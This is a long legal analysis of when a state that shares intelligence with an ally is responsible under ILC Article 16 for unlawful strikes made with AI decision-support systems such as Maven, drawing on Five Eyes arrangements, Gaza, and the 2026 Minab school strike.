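# State responsibility for sharing data that feeds another state's AI-enabled targeting

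## State responsibility, Article 16 and intelligence sharing between allies

State responsibility is the branch of international law on when a state has broken its obligations and what it owes afterwards. It covers help as well as direct action, so a state that passes intelligence to an ally can itself be responsible if the ally uses it in an unlawful attack. For example, State A's intelligence agency intercepts a mobile phone and passes its location to State B, which is fighting a war. State B enters the location into an AI decision-support system, which combines data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The system links the phone to other records and proposes its user as a target. An officer approves, and an aircraft strikes the house where the phone is. All those killed are civilians.

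State A, the contributing state, supplies data, a facility or other help. State B, the receiving state, gets that help and carries out the strike. State B's link to the deaths is plain because its own officer and aircraft caused them. State A's link is harder to establish because it fired no weapon, chose no target, and may have learned of the strike from the news.

Most of the relevant rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), known as the ILC Articles. The commission, a United Nations body of independent legal experts, issued them with an official commentary. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2001 and has regularly commended them to governments, but it had not formally adopted them by the time of Harriet Moynihan's Chatham House paper *Aiding and Assisting* (2016). Their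 force comes mostly from customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, held that Article 16, the rule on helping another state to break the law, is customary law. Milanovic's *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (2021) notes that no state has formally opposed the rule since the commission finished its work, although the state practice the commission relied on was patchy. The rule's existence is therefore well established, but some of its content remains unsettled.

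### When an act is a state's own, and when it is wrongful

Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful when it is attributable to a state, meaning that it counts as the state's own, and breaches an obligation that binds the state at the time.

Attribution is usually straightforward. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, so State A's intercept analysts and State B's pilots both act for their states. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The strike would still be attributable to State B if its officer had skipped a check that its own manual required. A state also cannot defend its conduct by showing that its domestic law allowed it, because international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful.

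A private company's conduct counts as a state's if that state's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contractor that runs targeting software inside a military headquarters would often meet one of those tests. The law attributes to State B the conduct of the people who put the system into service, act on its proposals and release the weapon, because the software itself is neither a person nor an organ.

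For the strike to be wrongful it must also breach a rule, and in armed conflict the main source of rules is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, including whom and what a force may attack. Three of its rules apply to every attack:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
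- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan and decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

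Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach of any of these rules. If State B checked the phone's user as carefully as it feasibly could and was honestly and reasonably mistaken, the strike may have been lawful. If it accepted the software's proposal without checking, when a drone overhead could have shown children in the yard, the strike seems much harder to defend as lawful.

### What Article 16 requires

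Under Article 16, a state that "aids or assists" another in committing an internationally wrongful act is responsible if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and if the act "would be internationally wrongful if committed by that State". In other words, a state may not knowingly help another state do what both have a duty not to do. The rule has four elements, and a claim against State A fails if any of them is missing.

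The assisting state must provide help that has a real connection to the wrongful act. Many kinds of help qualify. Moynihan lists weapons, finance, logistics and the use of territory, and gives intelligence that locates targets for armed drones as an example. The help need not have been indispensable; according to the commission's commentary, it is enough that it "contributed significantly" to the act. Political approval alone does not normally count. On its face, sharing the phone's location easily meets this requirement.

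The receiving state must then commit a wrongful act. State A's responsibility is derivative, so if State B's strike complied with IHL and every other obligation, State A did not assist a wrongful act. The wrongful act need not be a breach of IHL. Milanovic's *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (2021), a shorter companion essay, gives the example of a state that supplies intelligence which its partner uses to invade a third country, in breach of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

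Knowledge is the most difficult element. The contributing state must know the circumstances that make the receiving state's conduct wrongful. Lawyers disagree over whether it must also intend to help bring that conduct about, because the commission's commentary refers to intent but Article 16 does not. State A certainly knew that it was sending a location to a state at war, but it may not have known anything about how State B would treat that location.

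Finally, the obligation must bind both states. As Milanovic explains, the two states' obligations must have the same content but can come from different sources. If two states are parties to different treaties that both forbid inhuman treatment, one can still be responsible for assisting the other's inhuman treatment. This matters for American alliances because the United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out distinction, proportionality and precautions in detail, while Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand all have. These three rules are also customary law, so the allies normally share the obligation. They would not share it if, say, State B had joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions and State A had not. State B would breach that treaty by dropping a cluster bomb, but State A could not be responsible under Article 16 for assisting that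 particular breach.

Article 16 applies only to help from one state to another. Help to an armed group falls under other rules.

### What the contributing state answers for

When all four elements are present, State A is responsible for passing on the location, and State B is responsible for the strike. The commission deliberately kept these responsibilities separate. A state is responsible for another state's act itself under Article 17, if it directs and controls the other state in committing the act, or under Article 18, if it coerces the other state into committing it. Sharing intelligence with a willing ally will rarely come close to direction and control or coercion.

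The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in an older case about US support for the contras, rebels who fought the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. It held the United States responsible for the planning, direction and support it had given, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The contras were not a state, so the case was about attribution and not about a rule like Article 16.

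A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, and repair the injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology. For State A, stopping might mean cutting off a feed of phone locations or changing the terms on which it supplies them. Its duty to repair is more limited because, as Moynihan points out, the commentary makes an assisting state responsible only "to the extent that its own conduct has caused or contributed to" the wrongful act. If State B had tracked the same phone with its own aircraft and would clearly have struck the house anyway, then on the commission's approach State A would not have to compensate for the deaths, even if its help was still wrongful. State A's share would be much larger if the location it supplied was the only lead, though the Articles give no formula for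 calculating that share. In either case State B remains fully responsible, because Article 19 preserves the responsibility of the state that commits the act.

State responsibility is separate from criminal guilt. It attaches to the state as a legal person, and its consequences are duties to stop and repair, not punishment. Criminal law deals with individuals, such as the officer who approved the strike or, conceivably, an analyst who knew what the location would be used for. Moynihan treats individual liability for aiding war crimes as a distinct body of law with its own criteria, which may need attention on the same facts. A state may be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no single person had the guilty mind that a war crimes conviction requires.

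### Five Eyes sharing and the UKUSA agreement

In the hypothetical, State A hands over one location on one occasion, but much sharing between close allies is more extensive. Milanovic describes partners who exchange single items, set up joint centres to fuse their information, or give each other access to their electronic systems. The best-documented arrangement of this kind is the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

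The Five Eyes alliance grew out of British and American cooperation against enemy communications in the Second World War. The two governments continued that partnership in peacetime under what became the UKUSA agreement of 1946, and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023). The committee, a group of British parliamentarians with access to secret material, finished taking evidence in November 2021, and its published text has many redactions. It found that the alliance had spread from signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) to every form of collection and assessment. Members share by default and withhold only for reasons of security or particular national sensitivity. Britain's chief of defence intelligence told the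 committee that imagery analysts "follow the sun", with a team at RAF Wyton in England handing a high-priority task to colleagues in Washington or St Louis, who hand it to Canada, after which it goes to Australia and New Zealand and then back to England. If a strike later goes wrong, several states may have contributed to the intelligence behind it.

Members do keep the right to withhold material. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, also told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that no partner may ask another to do something that would be unlawful for either of them. This rule is a real safeguard against states using an ally to get round their own law. It helps less with State A's problem, because under default sharing State B may have received the location without asking for it.

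The published UKUSA agreement shows how automatically intelligence can flow between allies. GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), released papers from 1940 to 1956 on 24 June 2010, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The latest version in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (2010) is a revision from October 1956, which a covering letter describes as only informally agreed at that point. Under this revision, the exchange of communications intelligence is "unrestricted" unless one party asks for an exclusion and the other agrees. An appendix requires each side to supply raw intercepts and finished product "continuously, currently, and without request". Either side may end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

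The 1956 text covers who may receive the material in much more detail than how they may use it. Its thirteen main paragraphs bar each party from passing intelligence, without the other's consent, to anyone who would exploit it commercially, but none restricts its use in an attack. An appendix on wartime cooperation calls for the combined effort to contribute as much as possible to the war, and treats planning for close battlefield support as a special case. Current terms may be quite different, but outsiders cannot check. The 1956 version was still the most recent that either government had made public when Privacy International's *UK Intelligence Sharing* (2018) appeared.

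The 1956 text sets different rules for third parties, which it defines as everyone beyond the United States and the Commonwealth. Washington and London each needed the other's agreement before dealing with them on communications intelligence. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were neither formal parties nor third parties, and they had to give assurances that they would follow the agreement's security rules. They were not quite equal to the two parties, since Washington and London each promised not to pass the other's intelligence product to them without consent, except as the two might agree from time to time.

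These consent rules create a kind of illegality separate from Article 16, which becomes relevant only when a state uses the data to commit a wrong. Milanovic observes that if State B forwards State A's data to an outside State C in breach of such a promise, State B may have wronged State A whatever State C then does with it. He expects the partners to settle such breaches confidentially rather than in court.

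Allies also use joint facilities, which are intelligence or military sites that a state runs with another state or hosts for it. Lawyers argue most about Pine Gap in Australia and Ramstein in Germany. The papers in NSA's release describe a signals centre in Melbourne in the 1950s that sat under Australia's Department of Defence, had an integrated staff from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and was under GCHQ's technical control. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reported that staff from the American and British agencies still work side by side at a number of sites. The host of such a site may contribute land, staff, data or all of these, and each contribution counts as separate conduct. If the host's analyst locates a target's phone, the analyst's work is ordinarily the host state's act under Article 4. If the host supplies only the land and permission to operate there,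 it may be responsible for giving that permission as a form of assistance.

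## How shared data reaches a strike through an AI targeting system

An ally's data usually enters a platform that merges it with many other feeds, and the officer who approves a strike sees the merged result. One such platform is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform in enough detail to trace how the phone location that State A shared would move through a similar system in State B.

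### From collection to damage assessment

When State A collects a phone's location, it knows which sensor detected the phone, how precise the location is, and why its analysts think the phone belongs to a fighter. Much of this information is not passed on, because agencies protect their sources. State B may receive only a phone number, coordinates, a time and a rough level of confidence. State A keeps a record of what it sent and on what conditions, but for many items the transfer is the last step it can observe directly.

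Software now handles part of the transfer too. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes a Maven feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to CSIS, it tracks American policy on releasing intelligence to foreigners, processes requests, and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. When the United States is the contributing state, its officials may therefore set a rule for a whole class of material without reviewing each item.

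State B's platform fuses the location with a great many other data points. The Maven installation at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that number has since grown significantly. State B's system might link the phone to a car in drone footage, the car to a house, and the house to a name on an older list. State A cannot follow this process unless its own staff work in the same headquarters or on the same platform.

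Data also tends to lose its origin during fusion. Software can tag every item with its source, but the officer who later relies on the data may never open the tag. Woodcock and Dorsey argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that integrated interfaces conceal layers of processing and make it hard for operators to question where data came from or how good it is. An officer who sees a house marked as a probable command post may not know that the case for it rests mainly on one foreign intercept. Losing track of origins can also make weak evidence look strong. If State A also gave the location to State C, and State C passed it to State B without a source label, State B might mistake two copies of one report for independent confirmation.

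The next steps are ranking and nomination. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. In State B, a high rank might lead an analyst to nominate the house for a strike. State A would not ordinarily see the score, the list or the reasons behind them, though a liaison officer might.

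An officer then decides whether to attack. In one interface, a Maven user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch its effects. State A may see the strike if it has a satellite or aircraft over the area. Otherwise it depends on the news and on what State B chooses to tell it.

Damage assessment, the check on what an attack hit, is State A's best chance to learn what its data led to, provided State B shares the results. It can also prompt further strikes, because Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes, according to Klare. If State A supplied the images taken after the first strike, its data could contribute to a second strike.

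### Four uses of shared data

How much State A could reconstruct afterwards depends on what State B used the data for.

The phone fix is a live location cue, useful for minutes or hours. State A can fairly easily trace the link between the cue and a strike by comparing the time of its message with the time of the attack. The danger is that a cue can prompt an attack before anyone has checked it. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi does not suggest that an ally supplied the cue, but an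 allied cue could lead to an attack in the same way.

Shared data can stay in a standing target database long after it is out of date. State A might report that a building houses a military headquarters, and State B might store the report for years before anyone plans an attack. By then the army may have moved out. State A may have corrected its own files, but the correction helps only if it reaches State B and someone there acts on it.

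With bulk data, State A might hand over all the call records from a region, which State B's software then searches for patterns, such as phones that are repeatedly at the same address at the same time. No single record identifies a target. State A knows what it supplied but not what State B found in it, and the finding may depend just as much on data from elsewhere. The raw intercepts that the UKUSA partners agreed to exchange are bulk data of this kind. Language models extend this kind of search. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by CSIS, said that they can take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and identify patterns over time.

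Training material is the hardest to trace. State A might supply drone footage in which its analysts have labelled military trucks, and State B's engineers might use it to train or tune a recognition model. Training on the footage changes the model's internal numerical settings, and the model can then run without the footage. Normally, nobody can identify the image that caused a particular detection. Deleting the footage would not undo its effect; the engineers would have to retrain or replace the model. If State A had mislabelled water tankers as missile carriers, the error could recur in every later campaign that used the model, including those State A did not know about.

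### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone footage with software. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and NATO acquired a version that year. In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before it. By 8 April the White House was counting more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list.

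Language models were part of the system by then. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used the model for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in the opening strikes. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

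Woodcock and Dorsey write that Maven now also includes Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. They cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces attacked in the first 96 hours. That figure is second-hand and fits poorly with CSIS's account that Anthropic had powered Maven's language features until then. Either way, an ally that studied Maven before agreeing to share data could find a different model handling that data a few months later.

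Officials insist that people stay in charge. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how much work a person does before deciding. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. A cut that large removes a great deal of clerical work, but also many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

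The worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. CSIS, however, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, since people still validate the software's labels. It offers no error rates to support this, and Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

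The published figures do not measure how well people catch the software's mistakes. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures cover object recognition by older versions of the software, so they are not an error rate for strikes in 2026. The official totals for Iran count the targets that forces struck but not the proposals that officers rejected, so they cannot show how often people overruled Maven. Even if the rejection rate were known to be low, the reason could be either good proposals or careless review.

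### Israel's systems in Gaza

The best-known figures on human review come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

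If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, Lavender would have marked some 3,700 people wrongly, though being marked did not necessarily mean being struck. The army disputed the account and, Chatham House reports, has said that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The figure for review time comes from one anonymous officer's recollection. It is evidence of how some officers worked at one stage of the war, but it does not show how Israel has worked since or how the United States has worked in Iran.

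### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found that two missiles hit the building a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor after children had moved there. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door.

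The most detailed death toll is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks it down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission's numbers match this count, since it attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

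Other totals are mostly higher. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead by 11 March, according to a *Washington Post* story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and 168 in other reports. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of more than 170 dead pupils, a figure that seems to count adults as children. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The totals probably differ because the sources counted at different times and included different people, and the early ones date from the confused first days. The detailed figures also depend heavily on Iranian authorities, and AP reported in September that there was still no final accounting of the casualties (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

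Central Command took the school's target coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once belonged to the compound, but walls and separate entrances had cut it off by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note never reached the commanders because the tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

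Several checks could have caught the error. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former analyst at the agency said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst also said that colleagues had repeatedly warned their seniors about records that were overdue for review. American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's September account of an unreleased Pentagon review, as relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

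### What is known about AI's part in Minab

Accounts of AI's role in the school strike have changed. In March officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same view from its sources. In May Klare described a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but still called AI's role unclear. By September officials who had taken part in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

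The review reportedly found that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the Minab entry. If the report is right, this was a form of automation bias in which people trusted the software to perform a check it may never have been built to make. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

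The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. The database entry was wrong before any model used it. No published finding shows that a model misidentified an image of the school as a military building, or that Claude proposed the school as a target. Officials have described a fast, AI-assisted process that had too few human checks and carried an old error through to a missile launch.

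The official findings are incomplete. The UN mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which is compatible with the planners mistaking the school for part of the base. The mission also found the school "clearly identifiable" and held that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", as Crust News quotes it. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

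The Pentagon had not released its own report by late November, according to O'Connor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing (transcribed in Rupar 2026). Officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

None of these accounts ties an ally's data to the strike. They trace the coordinates to an American database and the missed warning to a separate tool that the database could not read. An ally may still have contributed, because a target record can draw on many sources over many years and the Pentagon has not published the sources for this one. For instance, an ally could have described the compound accurately when the building was still part of the base. It would probably not have known in 2026 that American planners still relied on that description.

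## When shared data counts as aid or assistance

If an ally did describe the Minab compound to American planners years before the war, its report contributed to the strike in some sense, as did the company that sold the navy its fuel. A rule that covered every such contribution would make almost any ally responsible for almost any strike, so Article 16 requires a closer link between the help and the wrongful act. An article on Just Security, an online law forum, divides this link into scale (how much the help mattered) and remoteness (how indirectly it led to the act).

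### How strong the link must be

Under the commission's test, help need not be essential but must have "contributed significantly". The commission blurred this test a few paragraphs later, writing that assistance may be "only an incidental factor" in the act and may have contributed "only to a minor degree" to the injury. Moynihan considers the two passages inconsistent and prefers "significantly", because it appears where the commission defines the rule's scope and because the commission repeated it in its 2011 articles on international organisations. The passage on minor contributions also mainly concerns how much compensation an assisting state owes, so it is a weak basis for lowering the threshold.

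Lawyers also use "material" and "substantial", and each word would exclude different things:

- A "material" contribution makes the act easier in practice. The word would exclude a phone location that reached State B but that nobody there opened.
- A "significant" contribution probably has to do somewhat more. It might exclude a location that merely saved State B's analysts an hour of searching.
- A "substantial" contribution suggests a large part in the act. It might exclude a location that only confirmed what State B already believed, even if the confirmation was useful.

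The differences between these words may be smaller than they appear. The commission's 1978 draft commentary required help that made the wrongful act "materially easier", and Moynihan thinks the commission later avoided the word to prevent confusion with "material breach", a term from treaty law. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the Articles, wrote of "substantial involvement", which seems stricter. Another article on Just Security, by contrast, associates "substantial effect" with criminal liability and suggests that modest support may be enough for state responsibility. Milanovic does not choose between the words because the assessment will depend on the facts anyway. "Significant" is the best-supported candidate for the legal test, and the choice of word should matter only for help of middling importance.

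In Moynihan's examples, a base where attacking aircraft refuel contributes significantly to the attack if the target would be much harder to reach without it, but it is doubtful that giving ten jeeps to traffic police contributes significantly to abuses elsewhere, even if this frees other jeeps for use in them. Intelligence can also free resources. If State A watches State B's northern border, State B can move its own drones south and use them in an unlawful strike there. State A's border reports would probably be too remote from that strike to count as assistance. Moynihan adds, however, that if the assisting state knows its partner will divert resources to illegal ends, that knowledge is itself evidence of a link.

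Help can also be so important that some lawyers would no longer call it assistance. Haataja's *Complicity in Unlawful Offensive Cyber Operations Under International Law on State Responsibility* cites an example from the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations. According to the manual, a state that supplied a "uniquely effective and indispensable" decryption capability for an operation would be conducting the operation jointly.

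*Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2018) records that experts at a 2018 meeting in Nottingham disagreed about where assistance ends and joint wrongdoing begins. One participant proposed a "but for" test, under which a state is a joint wrongdoer if the act would not have happened without its help. Others found this problematic, and the group was unsure how to treat help that merely speeds up an act. Another suggestion was to ask whether the helping state's own organs or agents carry out the wrongful conduct. This second test fits the commission's commentary better, because the commission expressly allowed for assistance without which the wrongful act could not have occurred. Under it, State A is an assisting state rather than a joint wrongdoer, even if State B could never have found the house alone, as long as only State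 B's people plan and carry out the attack.

### Omissions and automatic feeds

On the traditional view, only positive acts count as aid or assistance. Milanovic cites the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, under which complicity requires a state to act, but a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing. Several scholars question whether omissions should be excluded. The lawyer Vaughan Lowe, whom Moynihan cites, gives a state's failure to apply mandatory sanctions as an example of assistance.

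Each transmission in an automatic data feed seems to be an act of State A, not an omission, even if State A does nothing after the first day except leave the feed on. State A's equipment collects each location and sends it under a rule that State A's officials set, much as a standing order at a bank keeps making payments without a fresh decision. State A therefore cannot escape Article 16 by pointing out that no analyst chose to send a particular item. A feed that was lawful when it began can become wrongful assistance if State A learns enough about how State B uses it and keeps sending data.

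Failing to correct old data is an omission, and on the traditional view it falls outside Article 16, although it may breach a stricter duty under another rule. Suppose State A reported a military headquarters to State B in 2020, discovers in 2026 that the building is now a clinic, and does not tell State B. The original report was an act, but State A made it without knowing what it learned in 2026. The position changes if State A sends the entry again, for instance in a monthly copy of its whole database, because the omission is then part of a misleading act. The same is true if State A sends a phone's location but leaves out the fact that the phone now belongs to the target's daughter.

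Shared access is harder to classify. State A may let State B's analysts search its database instead of sending them data. Keeping the server running and the accounts open is probably a positive act, because State A is providing a service. But State A could argue that it only failed to close an account, and the commission's commentary does not settle the point.

### Coordinates, database entries, bulk metadata and training data

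Sharing a target's coordinates is the easiest case. In Milanovic's example, one state tells another where a person is, the other detains and tortures that person, and the information meets the requirement because it made the detention possible. The location of State B's target meets it in the same way. Milanovic also observes that the recipient will almost inevitably use intelligence relevant enough to contribute substantially to a wrongful act, since officials cannot unlearn what they have read. There would be no link if State B never used the location or had stopped relying on it by the time of the strike.

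A database entry can contribute to a wrongful strike even if it is years old. If State B strikes a building in 2026 because State A listed it as a headquarters in 2020, the entry contributed as much as a fresh report would have. This is true even if State B failed to check the entry, because a wrongful act can have several causes, but that failure makes it much less likely that State A knew what would happen. If State B investigated the building afresh and found its own reasons to attack, the old entry might only have prompted the investigation.

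When State A shares bulk metadata, such as ten million call records, the sensible way to assess its contribution is to compare the search State B ran with the search it could have run without any of those records. A single record almost never contributes significantly, but State A handed over the whole set. If the pattern that led to the house appears only in State A's records, the contribution is significant, even though no one at State A ever saw the pattern.

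Training data is usually the shared data most remote from a strike. Labelled footage that slightly improves a general vehicle-recognition model resembles capacity-building aid, which Moynihan says will not necessarily meet the threshold. Otherwise, she points out, states could hardly ever help each other build capacity lawfully. Specialised training data could be closer. Suppose State B's model cannot recognise a certain missile carrier until State A supplies 5,000 labelled images of it, and State B then strikes a water tanker that the model mistook for one. State A's images gave the model the ability that State B used in the strike, and they may also have caused the mistake. Engineers could test whether they did by retraining the model without the images and running it on the same scene. The result would be good but not conclusive evidence, because two training runs on the same data can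 produce slightly different models.

### A target with five sources

Most planned strikes rely on several sources. Suppose State B's AI decision-support system gives points to each source on a house, adds them up, and proposes the house for attack if the total is high enough. The house has 100 points in all. Real systems are much more complex, but this example shows why removing one source is an imperfect test.

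| Source | Points | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| State A's phone location | 30 | 70 |
| State B's drone footage | 25 | 75 |
| An informer | 20 | 80 |
| An old file on the house | 15 | 85 |
| A radio intercept | 10 | 90 |

If the system proposes any house with at least 60 points, it would still propose this one without the location State A supplied, or without any single one of the other four sources. Under a but-for test, none of the five sources would count as a cause, even though the system had no other reason to propose the house. The commission's standard avoids this result. State A probably made a significant contribution, since it supplied the weightiest of the five sources.

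If the system instead requires 75 points, only removing the location State A supplied takes the house off the list. State A assisted under either threshold, since its help was already significant, but the higher one may change what it owes. The commission wrote that where help was a necessary element of the wrongful act, the injury can be attributed to both states at once. Under the lower threshold, State A could argue that the strike would clearly have happened anyway and that it owes no compensation for the deaths.

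The result might be different if State A had supplied only the radio intercept. Haataja discusses a close parallel, in which one state tells another about a software vulnerability and the second state uses it in an attack that exploits several. That information might be only an incidental factor, too indirectly related to the attack to count. The intercept, which contributed 10 points out of 100, might be incidental too, but no court has set a percentage, and the word "significantly" should not be read as implying one.

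The points can also understate State A's role. State B may have sent its drone to the house because of the phone location State A shared, and questioned the informer because of what the drone saw. In that case, removing the phone location would remove 75 of the 100 points rather than 30. A claimant would need to know the order in which the evidence arrived as well as its weight.

A proposal does not always lead to a strike, and the officer may have approved this one because the phone showed that the target was at home that evening. Without the location, State B might have attacked the next morning, when the neighbours' children were at school. Here the legal test should probably be whether this particular strike would have happened without the location, not just whether State B would have hit the house sooner or later. Milanovic's discussion of torture supports this. If a state reveals that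 a prisoner is terrified of insects and the interrogators exploit it, he considers the link sufficient because they would not otherwise have tortured the prisoner in that particular way.

Some states can't check allied data against their own sources. *Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by two Dutch military lawyers, reports that during the air campaign against Islamic State, French officials compared target files with French intelligence, while the Netherlands lacked that capability and had to rely on what the coalition provided. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft struck a car-bomb factory in Hawija, and at least 70 civilians died. In September, they bombed a family home in Mosul that planners had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. The article attributes both incidents to insufficient intelligence. It adds that the attacks may have been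 lawful, in which case Article 16 would not apply to whoever supplied the intelligence. The campaign still shows that allied data can make up most of the case for a target.

### When the data passes to a third state

States sometimes pass on data they receive from other states. In the case discussed here, State A gives data to State B, State B passes it to State C, and State C carries out the unlawful strike. The best-documented example of the second transfer is the United States sharing signals intelligence with Israel.

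Under the main agreement, the NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2013), the agency "routinely sends" its Israeli counterpart, the Israeli SIGINT National Unit, both raw collection and material that analysts have already screened. Raw collection includes unevaluated transcripts, voice recordings and metadata. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agreement, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. shares raw intelligence data with Israel, leaked document shows* (2013) dates to 2009.

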